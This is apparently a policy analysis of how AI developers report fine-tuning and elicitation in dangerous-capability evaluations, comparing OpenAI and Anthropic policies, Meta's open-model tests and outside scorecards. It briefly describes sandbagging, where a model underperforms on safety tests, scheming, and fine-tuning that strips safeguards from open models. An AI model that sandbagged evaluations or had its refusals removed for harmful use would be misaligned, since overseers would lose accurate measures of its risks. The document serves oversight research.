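The rating also took account of the bottleneck tests, which cover steps where a real attacker might fail. In April, Meta compared Muse Spark on these tests with three open models that it called A, B and C. Model A scored 56.3 per cent on biological threats, compared with Muse Spark's 50.0 per cent, and 53.3 per cent on chemical threats, compared with 66.7 per cent. Both scored 92.0 per cent on carrying out an operation. Models B and C scored zero on chemical threats and under 30 per cent on biological ones.

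At least one model that anyone could already download was therefore about as capable on these tests as one that Meta would release only with safeguards. Meta had a good reason not to name Model A, because the name would tell an attacker what to download. But without the name, nobody outside Meta can repeat the test on Model A or compare the result with whatever its developer said about its safety.

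Meta named the open models it tested for social engineering, which means tricking people into giving up information or access. Muse Spark scored 57.3, Kimi K2.5 54.0, Qwen3 47.2 and DeepSeek V3 41.2. Meta chose open models because the closed ones refused too often.

These scores are all for a finished model, and Meta doesn't describe fine-tuning any of its rivals' models. The scores help show what an attacker can get without doing any training, which is the starting point for a worst-case estimate.

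### Fine-tuning by outsiders

Anyone who doubts Meta's ratings can train the open models and measure the result. Meta makes the training easy for ordinary customers. The PyTorch team wrote that its TorchTitan software supported supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning of Muse Spark from the day of release.

Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) estimates the hardware needed to fine-tune Glimmer. Supervised fine-tuning of all the weights takes eight H100 chips, while the LoRA method takes one. Reinforcement learning with LoRA runs on one chip, but slowly, and reinforcement learning on all the weights usually takes more than eight.

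Eight H100 chips cost about $2,700 a week at the rate assumed earlier of $2 an hour per chip. A university group could afford that, and it is far below the budget OpenAI assumed for an attacker. Muse Spark Open has about 27 times as many parameters, so training it would need much more memory.

According to Casper and colleagues, users have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards, and researchers have found variants trained for malicious tasks. Casper and colleagues also cite studies in which fine-tuning brought out harmful behaviour and capabilities in models that were fairly safe as released. Even harmless fine-tuning can have this effect. These findings show that an open model may stop refusing harmful requests once people modify it, but they don't show how much dangerous skill an attacker could add to a particular model.

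An outsider checking a capability claim needs chips, good training data and a reliable test, and has to publish enough detail for others to judge the run. O'Brien and colleagues did this with their own models, and someone could do the same with Glimmer.

An outsider would also need to know what result would prove the developer wrong. OpenAI published one such score for gpt-oss, on TroubleshootingBench. Meta defines high risk as a substantial contribution to a threat scenario, which is a matter of judgement. A researcher who raised Glimmer's biology scores by 20 points would still have to argue with Meta about whether the model was high risk.

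## What do the system cards of closed models say about fine-tuning?

Anyone with enough hardware can fine-tune Muse Glimmer and compare the result with Meta's ratings. Outsiders can do this with a closed model only if the company sells fine-tuning as a service. Otherwise, they depend on the system card and the safety policy behind it. In two system cards from 2026, OpenAI mentions that fine-tuning could raise a model's capabilities above its test results. Anthropic promised a minimum amount of fine-tuning in its 2025 safety policy and dropped the promise in February 2026.

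As with gpt-oss, a reader needs to know whether the developer only removed refusals or also trained the model for a dangerous skill, and which version it used in each test.

### OpenAI's promise depends on who can get the weights

OpenAI wrote in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, the forerunner of its 2025 policy, that fine-tuning, tailored prompts and similar enhancements might bring out more of a model's ability in a given area. It gave this as a reason for dividing risks into separate categories.

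In its 2025 policy, OpenAI promises that for every model it assesses, it will test a version that almost never refuses, which "may require a separate model variant". It also says evaluators should adapt their methods to the access attackers are likely to have, "e.g. doing finetuning if the weights will be released". At most, this commits OpenAI to fine-tuning for dangerous skills when it plans to publish the weights.

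The condition makes sense for ordinary users of a closed model, who can only send it prompts. Customers who buy fine-tuning can do more. A separate part of the policy requires OpenAI to assess an existing model again if offering fine-tuning for it makes the earlier assessment "no longer reasonably applicable".

OpenAI's policy requires strong security controls for models rated High or above, partly because stolen weights would be dangerous. It doesn't require those controls below High, and its rule on elicitation doesn't require testing what a thief could train the model to do. A "below High" rating for a closed model may therefore mean only that the model stays below High as long as nobody outside the company trains it further.

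The policy also gives a reason for fine-tuning that is unrelated to access and applies equally to closed and open models. OpenAI lists "sandbagging", in which a model performs worse on safety tests than it would in real use, as a risk it is still researching. It proposes responding with either an elicitation method that overcomes the problem or "a conservative upper bound" on what the model would have scored. Training the model on the tested skill is one such method. The second option would amount to estimating the margin *b*, though OpenAI doesn't explain how it would do so.

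OpenAI says in a footnote that if it fine-tunes, compresses or distils a model it has already judged to be below High, the new version will ordinarily need no extra safety measures unless OpenAI has reason to suspect a significant increase in capability. The evidence on this is mixed. Biology training improved gpt-oss only slightly, but Meta's Muse Spark became much better at hacking challenges between one version and the next.

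### What OpenAI reported in 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 2026) describes a ChatGPT model that answers quickly because it runs at low reasoning effort, meaning that it does little step-by-step work before replying. OpenAI tested the model's hacking ability at a much higher effort setting, which users never get, and treated it as High in cybersecurity because of those results. It was the first Instant model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, and also the first in biology and chemistry. OpenAI kept its promise to use the strongest settings here, and doing so affected the cybersecurity rating.

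The promise about refusals is harder to check. One of the four biology tests in the card has multiple-choice questions on practical know-how, the same kind of test that OpenAI used on gpt-oss. OpenAI writes that on some of these questions "models respond with refusals or safe completions". A safe completion helps in general terms but leaves out the dangerous part. The policy calls for a version of the model with a negligible rate of safety-based refusals on such tests, so either the refusals were rare enough to count as negligible or OpenAI didn't use such a version for every score.

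Removing refusals can change a model's scores a lot or hardly at all, as the gpt-oss results showed. OpenAI already treats GPT-5.5 Instant as High in biology, so a score that is somewhat too low would matter only for judging whether the model reaches Critical, the level above.

In a general introduction to its capability tests, OpenAI says it tested "a variety of elicitation methods, including scaffolding and prompting where relevant" (scaffolding is the supporting software around a model, such as tools and instructions for using them). It calls the results a lower bound on the model's capabilities and says that further prompting or fine-tuning, longer runs, new kinds of interaction, or different scaffolding might bring out more.

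The statement mentions fine-tuning only as a method that could raise the model's capabilities beyond what OpenAI measured. A reader would conclude that OpenAI did not train the model for dangerous skills, which is consistent with its policy for closed models. But the statement doesn't rule out such training, because "including" leaves the list open. A sentence such as "We did not fine-tune the model for these evaluations" would have made this clear without revealing anything useful to attackers or competitors.

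Three months later, the same statement appeared word for word in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card for updated versions of two ChatGPT models called Sol and Luna. The repeated wording is probably a standard disclaimer. It indicates how OpenAI regards its tests in general, but little about how hard the company tried with a particular model.

The introduction to the August card seems to contradict the disclaimer. OpenAI writes there that it evaluates the models at maximum reasoning effort "to get an upper bound of capabilities", but in the section on capability tests it calls the evaluations a lower bound. These claims can both be true, because maximum effort gives the highest score among the settings that OpenAI offers, but a model that someone has modified might score higher. Someone who reads only the introduction could easily think that the upper bound covers modified models too.

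OpenAI distinguishes model versions well in this card. In August 2026, "GPT-5.6 Sol" referred to two different models, because ChatGPT received the update while the coding tool Codex and the ChatGPT Work service kept the July version. OpenAI labels the models by month, states which products use each one, and bases its ratings of the August versions on their own test results. Without the labels, a reader could easily have applied one model's scores to the other.

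### High is no longer the threshold in dispute

The August card has more detail than earlier ones on how OpenAI reaches its biology ratings. It groups the tests by capability level and gives the number of scores that passed OpenAI's indicative thresholds. Each of the two models passed three of the four tests for the High level, so OpenAI continued to treat both as High.

This helps to answer METR's question about what counts as High. In 2025, OpenAI kept o3 below High even though it had fallen short of the experts only on ProtocolQA. In 2026, passing three of the four tests was enough for High. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI has changed some of the tests, and its indicative thresholds may not equal the expert baselines. Still, a weak score on ProtocolQA no longer keeps a model out of the High category. OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 Instant as High even though it and every model it was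 compared with scored below the experts' 54 per cent on that test.

The four tests for High in the August card are ProtocolQA, TroubleshootingBench, the know-how questions and virology questions from SecureBio. If the indicative thresholds were close to the published expert baselines, the fine-tuned gpt-oss would have passed two of the four, and might have needed only one more to be treated as High under the 2026 reasoning. OpenAI's upper-bound claim about gpt-oss would then depend on the model staying below the thresholds on both debugging tests, since an attacker who raised its score enough on either one could bring it to High.

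For models already rated High, OpenAI still needs to support the claim that they are below Critical. In biology, it defines Critical as the ability to help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or to complete the whole engineering process without human help. Its policy is to halt further development of a model at that level until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, so wrongly rating a model below Critical could let development continue without them.

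OpenAI thinks designing new pathogens is an important obstacle at the Critical level, and it tests for this with protein and DNA design tasks. It reports that neither model passed the indicative threshold on either of two evaluations, and concludes that neither needs to be treated as Critical. The card's overview lists three tests at this level. OpenAI may have left one out because it has no threshold or because it is new, but a reader cannot tell from the count which two tests support the conclusion.

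How reassuring this result is depends on how hard OpenAI tried to draw out the model's abilities. Design tasks are specialised, and a general-purpose chat model has presumably had much less practice at them than at answering questions. A low score might mean that the model lacks the underlying ability, or only that nobody had trained it to apply that ability to such problems. OpenAI's statement that more fine-tuning could bring out further capabilities also applies to these tests, and the card gives no estimate of how large the gains might be.

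The same reasoning applies to AI self-improvement, the only one of OpenAI's three categories in which it still rates these models below High. OpenAI based this rating for GPT-5.5 Instant on tests of "final checkpoints", so at least in this case readers know that it didn't rely on an earlier and possibly weaker copy.

### Anthropic's promises before 2026

Anthropic sets out its commitments in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it first published in September 2023 and has revised several times. Like OpenAI, Anthropic defines capability thresholds and ties stronger safeguards to them. The first version of the policy mentioned using 1 per cent of compute for elicitation and required a "6x buffer" between the tested model and the threshold. Anthropic removed both figures in October 2024.

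The 1 per cent figure presumably referred to the computing used to train the model. For gpt-oss, which took 2.1 million H100-hours to train, it would mean 21,000 hours, or about $42,000 at $2 an hour. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker who could spend more than twenty times as much. For a model that took 50 million hours to train, 1 per cent would match a $1 million attack. The standard was therefore weak for small models and stronger for large ones, but outsiders could at least have compared it with what an attacker might spend.

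The buffer came close to a published value for *b*. Anthropic measured it in "effective compute", which expresses any improvement in a model as the amount of extra training computing that would have had the same effect. A sixfold buffer meant that a model should still be below the threshold after an improvement equal to six times its training computing. The buffer seems to have been meant mainly for growth between one model and the next, but effective compute could in principle also measure the improvement from an attacker's fine-tuning.

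Anthropic dropped both figures because it found that specific methods can become outdated, and because the science of evaluation was not mature enough for confident predictions of the right buffer size. It promised instead to match the effort expected of potential attackers and to informally estimate how further scaling and research would affect its results.

In the same month, Anthropic admitted to some lapses under the old rules, in an account still on its page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026). Some evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or keeping the best of several answers. Anthropic had not designed the tests in one area to establish the sixfold buffer, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. It said it believed the risk of "substantial under-elicitation" was low.

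An Anthropic employee who had worked on the policy gave a different account in the discussion under *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critical commentary on the revision. The employee wrote that there had been "significant under-elicitation", but that the models were so far from the thresholds that better elicitation was unlikely to have taken them across. The models were safe on both accounts, but the official one depends on the tests having come reasonably close to the models' real abilities, while the employee's depends on the models' distance from the thresholds. The employee's argument therefore stops working as models approach a threshold, while the official one still works if the tests are accurate.

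### The minimum in version 2.2

The most detailed commitment on fine-tuning is in version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in effect from May 2025. To keep a model under ordinary safeguards, Anthropic had to show that the model was unlikely to reach a capability threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements", which are improvements made after the original training, including fine-tuning. The policy therefore required an upper-bound claim about a closed model's capabilities.

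Anthropic set out several requirements for making the claim:

- Researchers had to show that they could not get useful enough results on the relevant tasks, with enough resources to extrapolate to realistic attackers.
- They had to assume that users might get round the safeguards and that somebody might steal the weights, and so had to test models without safety training that could hide their abilities.
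- They had to consider how much an attacker could gain from supporting software, fine-tuning and expert prompting.
- "At minimum", they had to do basic fine-tuning for following instructions, using tools and reducing refusals.
- They had to forecast informally how much further training and elicitation would improve the results before the next full round of tests.

The guaranteed minimum covers general usefulness and refusals, but not training on biology or any other dangerous subject. Anthropic only had to "consider" fine-tuning for dangerous skills, which it could do by running an experiment or by reasoning about one. A developer could therefore comply fully without doing the kind of training OpenAI did on gpt-oss.

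Even so, this went further than OpenAI's policy on closed models, because Anthropic treated theft as a possibility from the start. In a footnote, it says it leaves headroom in case someone pushes the model past a threshold, either by using Anthropic's own fine-tuning products or by stealing the model in the months after testing and modifying it. It considers only methods that "a moderately resourced group" could use without building large amounts of custom infrastructure or using confidential information. It concedes in the same footnote that these effects are very difficult to estimate.

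The better-equipped attacker OpenAI assumed for gpt-oss might not fit that description. If the two companies had fine-tuned the same model, each with its own attacker in mind, they could have reached different upper bounds that were both correct.

In version 2.2, Anthropic also promised a new full assessment when a model became notably more capable, meaning either a fourfold gain in effective compute or six months of accumulated progress in fine-tuning and other elicitation. It counted in months because it had no way to measure that progress directly. If Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it had to treat the model as having crossed it. This rule covered uncertainty that Anthropic recognised, but weak elicitation could still produce false reassurance.

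### What changed in version 3

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its whole *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Version 3.0 dropped the requirements on elicitation, including the minimum on fine-tuning, and uses the word "elicitation" only in its log of earlier changes. Version 3.4, which took effect in July, did not restore the requirements. Anthropic may well still fine-tune its models in capability tests, but its policy no longer commits it to doing so.

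The introduction explains the rewrite mainly as a response to a collective action problem, in which the least careful developers would set the pace if one careful developer paused while others carried on. That argument bears on when to halt or add safeguards, but not on how to test a model. Anthropic comes closer to a reason elsewhere in the policy, where it writes that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. It made a similar argument in 2024 for removing the 1 per cent figure and the buffer. Each revision has made the policy easier to follow as methods change, but has left outsiders with less to hold the company to.

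Anthropic has replaced detailed testing rules with a Risk Report, published every three to six months, that covers all its publicly available models. The company promises to put "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk, to describe its evaluations and their results, and to discuss whether it believes it has crossed any thresholds. A Risk Report could include a full account of fine-tuning, with the data, compute and stopping rule, but the policy doesn't require it.

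It also allows Anthropic to withhold such an account. Anthropic may remove material from the public version to protect "technical details of our models and training methodologies", among other reasons. A description of how the company fine-tuned a model to make it more dangerous could be removed for that reason or for public safety.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) improves on this by requiring the company to disclose that each redaction exists and to aim for a brief justification. Anthropic says its previous Risk Report already did this. Readers can therefore see when Anthropic has removed a detail, but they get no sign of details that the full report never contained, such as the number of training steps if nobody recorded it.

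Like OpenAI, Anthropic has moved past its lower threshold for biological and chemical weapons. It says it will maintain or improve its existing protections against people with basic technical training who want help with known weapons. It is harder to determine whether a model has reached the next level, which concerns new weapons. Since May 2026, Anthropic has said a model reaches this level if it can stand in for the scarce specialists a well-resourced team would otherwise need to recruit. Its example of such a team is a programme with millions of dollars and support from recent PhD graduates of leading universities.

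A team with that much money could afford a serious fine-tuning run if it had the weights. Anthropic recognises the danger in its policy's recommendations to the industry, where it writes that developers should make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers are unlikely to cause a catastrophe with "stolen or modified model weights". But it treats this as a security matter, and explains that it cannot commit to these recommendations unless other companies follow them. Good security would make the question of fine-tuning less urgent, but it doesn't show what would happen if the security failed.

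Tests can also become too weak to rule out that a model has reached a capability threshold, even before anyone considers how an attacker might train it. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it decided that the model had not reached the level of fully automating the work of a junior AI researcher. But in the system cards for both Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, it said that ruling this out with confidence was "increasingly difficult" and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. Rather than rely only on that judgement, Anthropic published a separate report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work.

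### From April 2025 to August 2026

The table sets the policies beside the two OpenAI cards, in order of date.

| Date | Document | What it commits to or reports on fine-tuning | What it adds about the limits of the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI's policy | A version that almost never refuses; further fine-tuning if OpenAI will release the weights | One-time elicitation gives a lower bound |
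| May 2025 | Anthropic's policy, version 2.2 | Basic fine-tuning as a minimum, including fewer refusals; must consider what attackers could gain from more | Headroom for theft and for customers' fine-tuning |
| February 2026 | Anthropic's policy, version 3.0 | No commitment | Anthropic may redact training methods |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant card | Elicitation included scaffolding and prompting; fine-tuning could bring out more | Results are a lower bound; models refused some questions on one test |
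| July 2026 | Anthropic's policy, version 3.4 | No commitment | Anthropic must disclose each redaction |
| August 2026 | GPT-5.6 card, August update | The same statement as in May | Maximum effort gives an "upper bound"; results are a lower bound |

Disclosure has improved in some respects over these sixteen months. OpenAI now shows how many tests a model passed at each level in biology, and Anthropic must disclose when it has removed something. But on fine-tuning, Anthropic's written commitments have weakened and OpenAI's statements have stayed general. No passage in the table gives an amount of data or compute, or a stopping rule.

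The companies have some reason for this. Training a model to be good at designing pathogens creates something dangerous that could be stolen, and both companies already apply safeguards for the lower threshold, whatever fine-tuning would show. A developer can also argue that few attackers will ever be able to train a closed model. These are reasons to do less fine-tuning or to keep its results secret, and they seem stronger for closed models than for open ones. But they don't explain why a company should leave readers unsure whether it did any. For each test a model failed, a system card could state whether the tested version had its refusals removed and whether it had been trained on that kind of task, and answering yes or no would reveal nothing sensitive.

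## How have independent scorers graded the public reports?

Several outside groups have used checklists to record which details developers give in their system cards. Two of them scored elicitation as a separate item, so their results give some idea of how often companies disclose fine-tuning. Neither scored gpt-oss on that item, and developers published much less about such training for the models that were scored.

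### Three system cards measured against STREAM

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations*, applied the STREAM standard, which they had helped to write, to three system cards from spring 2025: OpenAI's for o3, Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these cards because they were among the most detailed available. Some other companies had published no card for their leading model, or too little about chemical and biological tests to score. All three cards came out before STREAM, so the companies weren't trying to meet it.

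For each chemistry or biology benchmark, two of the three authors separately compared the card with every criterion, marked the criterion satisfied, partly satisfied or not satisfied, and wrote down their reasons. For lack of time, only one of them made the first assessment of the Gemini card. All three then met to settle disagreements, and voted in the few cases where they could not agree. Before fixing the scores, they sent their judgements to each company's safety team and considered any objections. The paper itself doesn't describe any objections. The team published its detailed reasoning in a separate spreadsheet.

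Some of STREAM's 28 criteria are alternatives, such as those for human graders and those for automated graders, so Reed and colleagues counted 23 in total. Sixteen of these were at least partly met by at least one card for at least one test, and eight of the 16 were fully met. No card met the other seven, even partly.

Those totals combine the best reporting from all three companies. The counts for individual tests were lower. OpenAI at least partly satisfied 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to ProtocolQA, but 8 of 22 for its long-form questions on biological threats. Anthropic's highest count for any test was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19.

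The companies often left out different things. For example, all three used a version of SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, but only Google DeepMind gave labelled confidence intervals, and only OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores. Each company could therefore improve its card by reporting the kinds of details that a competitor had already published.

That would not help with the seven criteria that nobody met, one of which is the elicitation criterion that covers fine-tuning. Since 16 and 7 add up to 23, no test in any of the three cards can have earned even the half point for meeting the minimum. The companies may still have written something about fine-tuning, because a developer could mention it and score zero for leaving out another item in the minimum. The team acknowledges that many developers give some basic information on elicitation, but thinks readers need more to judge whether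 a score is close to the model's real ability.

STREAM grades only the reporting, so the zeros are not evidence that the companies made too little effort. But a developer that missed only the elicitation criterion would still satisfy 22 of 23, or 96 per cent, while telling readers almost nothing about how it had raised the model's performance. Anyone using STREAM scores to judge an upper-bound claim should therefore look at the elicitation mark separately.

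Reed and colleagues suggest that companies leave these details out because they might help attackers or be commercially valuable. They propose that such companies publish as much as they can and show the rest to an independent third party, which would check the elicitation and publicly vouch for it.

Another of the seven unmet criteria concerns the results that would have changed a developer's conclusion. Anthropic had published thresholds for individual tests but had not explained how the results would combine into a higher or lower risk level. OpenAI had indicative thresholds but kept them internal. Reed and colleagues want developers to publish in advance an indicative set of results that would change their conclusion, which they could revise later. METR had asked OpenAI for something similar on gpt-oss.

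### How the choice of test can hide a gain

OpenAI reported in its card that o3 and an earlier model, o1, both scored 59 per cent on a version of the virology test in which the model picks a single correct answer. SecureBio later tested both models on the version it recommends, which requires the model to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44 per cent against o1's 35. Reed and colleagues think scores on the easier version may have reached a ceiling, so it could no longer distinguish the two models.

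A developer comparing a model before and after fine-tuning could be misled in the same way. Biology training raised gpt-oss's score on the multiple-choice test of practical know-how by only 0.3 points. There is no published evidence that the multiple-choice format hid a larger gain, but a harder version of the test would have been a useful check.

STREAM covers only chemical and biological benchmarks, so the scoring left out cybersecurity, red-teaming (experts trying by hand to draw out dangerous behaviour) and experiments that measure how much a model helps people. According to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, benchmarks made up about 40 per cent of Anthropic's biological-risk evaluations, 50 per cent of OpenAI's and 80 per cent of Google DeepMind's. The scoring may therefore have left out more than half of Anthropic's biological evidence, including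 any elicitation that Anthropic described only for the excluded tests.

Another scorer gave Anthropic much more credit for the same model. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, part of an index published in July 2025, rates Anthropic's chemical and biological reporting for Claude Opus 4 as having a "high level of detail" and Google DeepMind's for Gemini 2.5 Pro as moderate. The two scorers rank the companies in the same order. But the institute seems to have rewarded breadth, such as more than ten evaluations with human and AI comparisons, whereas Reed and colleagues asked whether a reader could interpret each result. Reed and colleagues accept that reasonable people could disagree with some of their marks even when using the same rubric.

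### The Future of Life Institute's elicitation indicator

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, particularly AI, publishes its AI Safety Index about twice a year. Its staff collect public documents and companies' survey answers, and a panel of outside experts then assigns grades.

One of the index's indicators covers how clearly a company explains its elicitation. The institute counts fine-tuning among the relevant techniques, along with prompting, tools, supporting software and extra computing per answer. Its grading sheet also refers to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires companies that sign it to match their elicitation to the abilities of likely misusers and names fine-tuning as one way to do so.

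The table lists the last two editions' entries on removing refusals and other extra training, along with the panel's grade for risk assessment as a whole. The Winter 2025 entries cover models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, and the Summer 2026 entries cover their successors, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Muse Spark.

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Risk assessment grade, Summer 2026 |
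|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Helpful-only versions in CBRN tests | Helpful-only versions in CBRN and AI research tests | C+ |
| OpenAI | "Custom post-training", such as helpful-only versions, without saying in which tests | Versions with fewer refusals, given to outside testers in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | None listed | None listed | C+ |
| Meta | Elicitation not mentioned | Helpful-only versions in CBRN and social-engineering tests | D+ |
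| xAI | Elicitation not mentioned | Versions without safeguards in tests of dual-use abilities | D- |
| DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba | Elicitation not mentioned | Elicitation not mentioned | F |
| Mistral | Not included | Elicitation not mentioned | F |

More companies now disclose something. Meta and xAI had no entries in the winter edition but did in the summer edition. Neither edition lists a company that trained its model on a dangerous skill. In the summer edition, the most any company reported was a version of its model with refusals reduced or removed.

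OpenAI's entry for GPT-5 was the vaguest, because its phrase "custom post-training" could mean removing refusals, teaching new skills or both. The phrase does not appear in the GPT-5.5 entry or in the standard statement on elicitation in the GPT-5.5 Instant card. OpenAI has either stopped this kind of training for closed models or only stopped mentioning it.

Google DeepMind reported a good deal of other elicitation. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the institute listed supporting software that made the model reflect on its work, tools, and 10 to 50 attempts at each cybersecurity challenge. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it also listed a mode in which the model does more reasoning. The institute lists no version with refusals removed, so readers can't tell from the indicator whether refusals lowered Gemini's scores.

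For Summer 2026, the institute also recorded whether each company had released the same version that it tested in its final safety evaluations. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had, while Google DeepMind had changed Gemini 3.1 Pro afterwards but described all the changes. This partly answers the question about starting checkpoints, and shows that a company can disclose this without much trouble.

The index grades one leading model per company, so the elicitation indicator doesn't cover gpt-oss or its fine-tuning. The summer edition also leaves out anything after 3 June 2026, including Meta's July report on Muse Spark 1.1, the release of Muse Glimmer and OpenAI's August update to its GPT-5.6 card.

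### What the panel's grades measure

The Risk Assessment grades in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) combine six indicators, including elicitation, outside testing, and rewards for people who report flaws. Each reviewer decides how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averages the reviewers' grades and keeps the individual ones confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much elicitation contributed to a company's grade.

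Google DeepMind received the same C+ as Anthropic and OpenAI, although the institute listed no version of Gemini with its refusals removed, so that factor evidently did not decide the top grades. In its summary, the panel placed Google DeepMind slightly behind the other two for less detailed reporting, but the difference was too small to change the grade.

In that summary, the institute credits the leading companies with "structured elicitation" using helpful-only versions of their models and supporting software. It also praises Anthropic for strong elicitation in its tests of autonomous research and scheming (a model secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend). It judges xAI's elicitation to be weak, even though xAI had tested versions without safeguards. The institute does not comment there on whether any company should have trained its model on dangerous tasks.

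These grades are based on the methods that companies described. The Future of Life Institute says it cannot verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. A reviewer who calls a company's elicitation strong therefore hasn't seen how well it worked.

The panel may also be stricter than most. Axios reports in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* that the institute has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of the reviewers have serious concerns about advanced AI. This could affect the letter grades, but it matters less for the elicitation indicator, which mostly lists techniques that anyone can look up in the cards.

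Five of the nine companies answered the institute's survey: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai. Mistral did not, but it objected to the result. It told Axios that the index penalises open-source work, because businesses that use Mistral's open-weight models decide how to fine-tune them and which safety controls to add. It also argued that open models that outsiders can examine are a check on a few companies deciding in private what is safe.

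Mistral's objection is reasonable for safeguards. Another of the index's indicators covers whether a company stops fine-tuning from disabling its safety measures, and the developer of an open-weight model can do little to prevent that. The objection is weaker for elicitation, because Mistral could fine-tune its own model before release and publish the results, as OpenAI did. Outsiders can examine an open model, but the public learns nothing about its dangers from that access until someone does the testing.

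### Evidence of weak elicitation

A checklist cannot detect a test that a company described properly but carried out badly. Critics have looked for signs of poor testing in the scores. The blogger thezvi, in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, argued that o1 scored so poorly on many of OpenAI's safety tests that he would not take them seriously. He also complained that the results did not come from the model OpenAI released. An implausibly low score is a useful warning because outsiders can notice it without the company's help, but only if they already have a good idea of what the model can do.

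Cases in which someone tested the same model twice provide stronger evidence. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, collected several in its essay on the 2025 reports, *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. Two involve RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks that each take a human engineer several hours.

- **Anthropic** reported a score of 0.21 on part of RE-Bench for Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 for its successor, Sonnet 3.7. METR had earlier got 0.51 out of Sonnet 3.6 on the same tasks.
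- **Google DeepMind** first reported about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability. It later allowed for several attempts at each task, and the score rose to about 0.72.
- **Meta** tested a model on a set of hacking tasks and got 5 per cent. Other researchers repeated the test with better elicitation and got 100 per cent.

In the Anthropic case, METR's score was 0.30 higher than Anthropic's, a gap ten times the difference Anthropic found between two generations of its model. If METR's higher score came from better elicitation, as Stein-Perlman assumes, the margin *b* was larger than the score Anthropic had reported for that model. Anthropic wrote that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. Stein-Perlman replies that the company should have explained why.

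The Google DeepMind case is mostly about how to score repeated attempts. Giving a model several attempts doesn't make it more capable on each one, but the higher score matters to someone who can pick the best result. In the Meta case, Stein-Perlman objects that Meta ruled out danger based on a test that didn't support that conclusion, though he doesn't think the model was actually dangerous.

He calls these examples cherry-picked, since he thinks outsiders have too little information for a systematic study. The examples show that large errors happen, but not how often. The testers found these errors without fine-tuning a model for a dangerous purpose. They needed only access to the model, a copy of the test and a better way of running it. Outsiders can't repeat a company's private fine-tuning run in that way if the model is closed, so a similar error there would be much harder to find.

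More broadly, Stein-Perlman, like Reed and colleagues, criticizes companies for rarely explaining why their results indicate safety or what would change their minds. He used to track companies' safety claims on two websites, AI Lab Watch and AI Safety Claims. According to the Future of Life Institute, he last updated them in September 2025, so neither covers 2026 system cards.

Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models grades openness about the original training instead. Its *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives OpenAI a zero for disclosing how it acquired its training data. The report bases the score on a passage in the o3 card where OpenAI lists its sources as public information from the internet, data from partners, and material from users, trainers and researchers. OpenAI was much more specific about its biology training data for gpt-oss.

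## Who can see the details that are not published?

A developer can leave a detail out of its system card and still show it to someone outside the company, such as a regulator, an auditor or a reviewer who has promised confidentiality. How well this replaces publication depends on why the developer withheld the detail and what the person who saw it may tell the public. Developers usually withhold details because the details could help attackers or competitors, or because staff have little time to write them up before a release.

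### Would the missing details help an attacker?

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that publishing their method could teach attackers how to carry out malicious fine-tuning. They decided that the benefits of openness outweighed this risk because they shared only "high-level details", such as the use of reinforcement learning with a web browser. They did not release the fine-tuned model's weights.

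The ten details an outsider needs about the run differ greatly in how much they would help an attacker, but that reasoning treats them all as a single secret.

| Detail | What an attacker would gain from it |
|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | Nothing |
| Training method | Little from the general method; more from the exact reward and software |
| Data | A great deal from the examples, something from the sources, very little from the number |
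| Compute | A rough idea of the price |
| Search over settings | Useful settings if the developer prints them; almost nothing from the number tried |
| Number of runs | Nothing |
| Stopping rule | Almost nothing |
| Held-out test | Possibly hazardous questions; nothing from the size of the test |
| Learning curve | A hint of whether more training would pay off |
| Threshold fixed in advance | Nothing, though a developer could train its model to stay just below it |

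OpenAI published some of the details about gpt-oss that are more useful to an attacker, such as many of its data sources and the methods that had not worked, which could save time. It withheld some of the least useful, such as the compute and the number of training steps. An attacker who learned that the biology run had used, say, 20,000 chip-hours would still need the questions, the training software and the people to run it.

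McCaslin and colleagues give examples of information that could be hazardous to publish: detailed instructions for acquiring a chemical or biological weapon or carrying out critical parts of an attack, and little-known facts about specific pathogens. A count of training steps is very different from these examples, and O'Brien and colleagues published such figures for their own fine-tuning attacks.

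Developers have good reasons to withhold some details. McCaslin and colleagues also warn of "attention hazards", where a publication draws malicious people to an idea they might have missed. Suppose a company reports that $20,000 of computing raised a model's score by ten points and that the curve was still rising. Attackers would learn that the method is cheap and that more money would probably buy more capability. Details that are harmless separately can also be more useful together. The developer of an open-weight model cannot withdraw either the model or the description after releasing them. A company that had to publish everything might also skip the experiment, which its own policy may not require.

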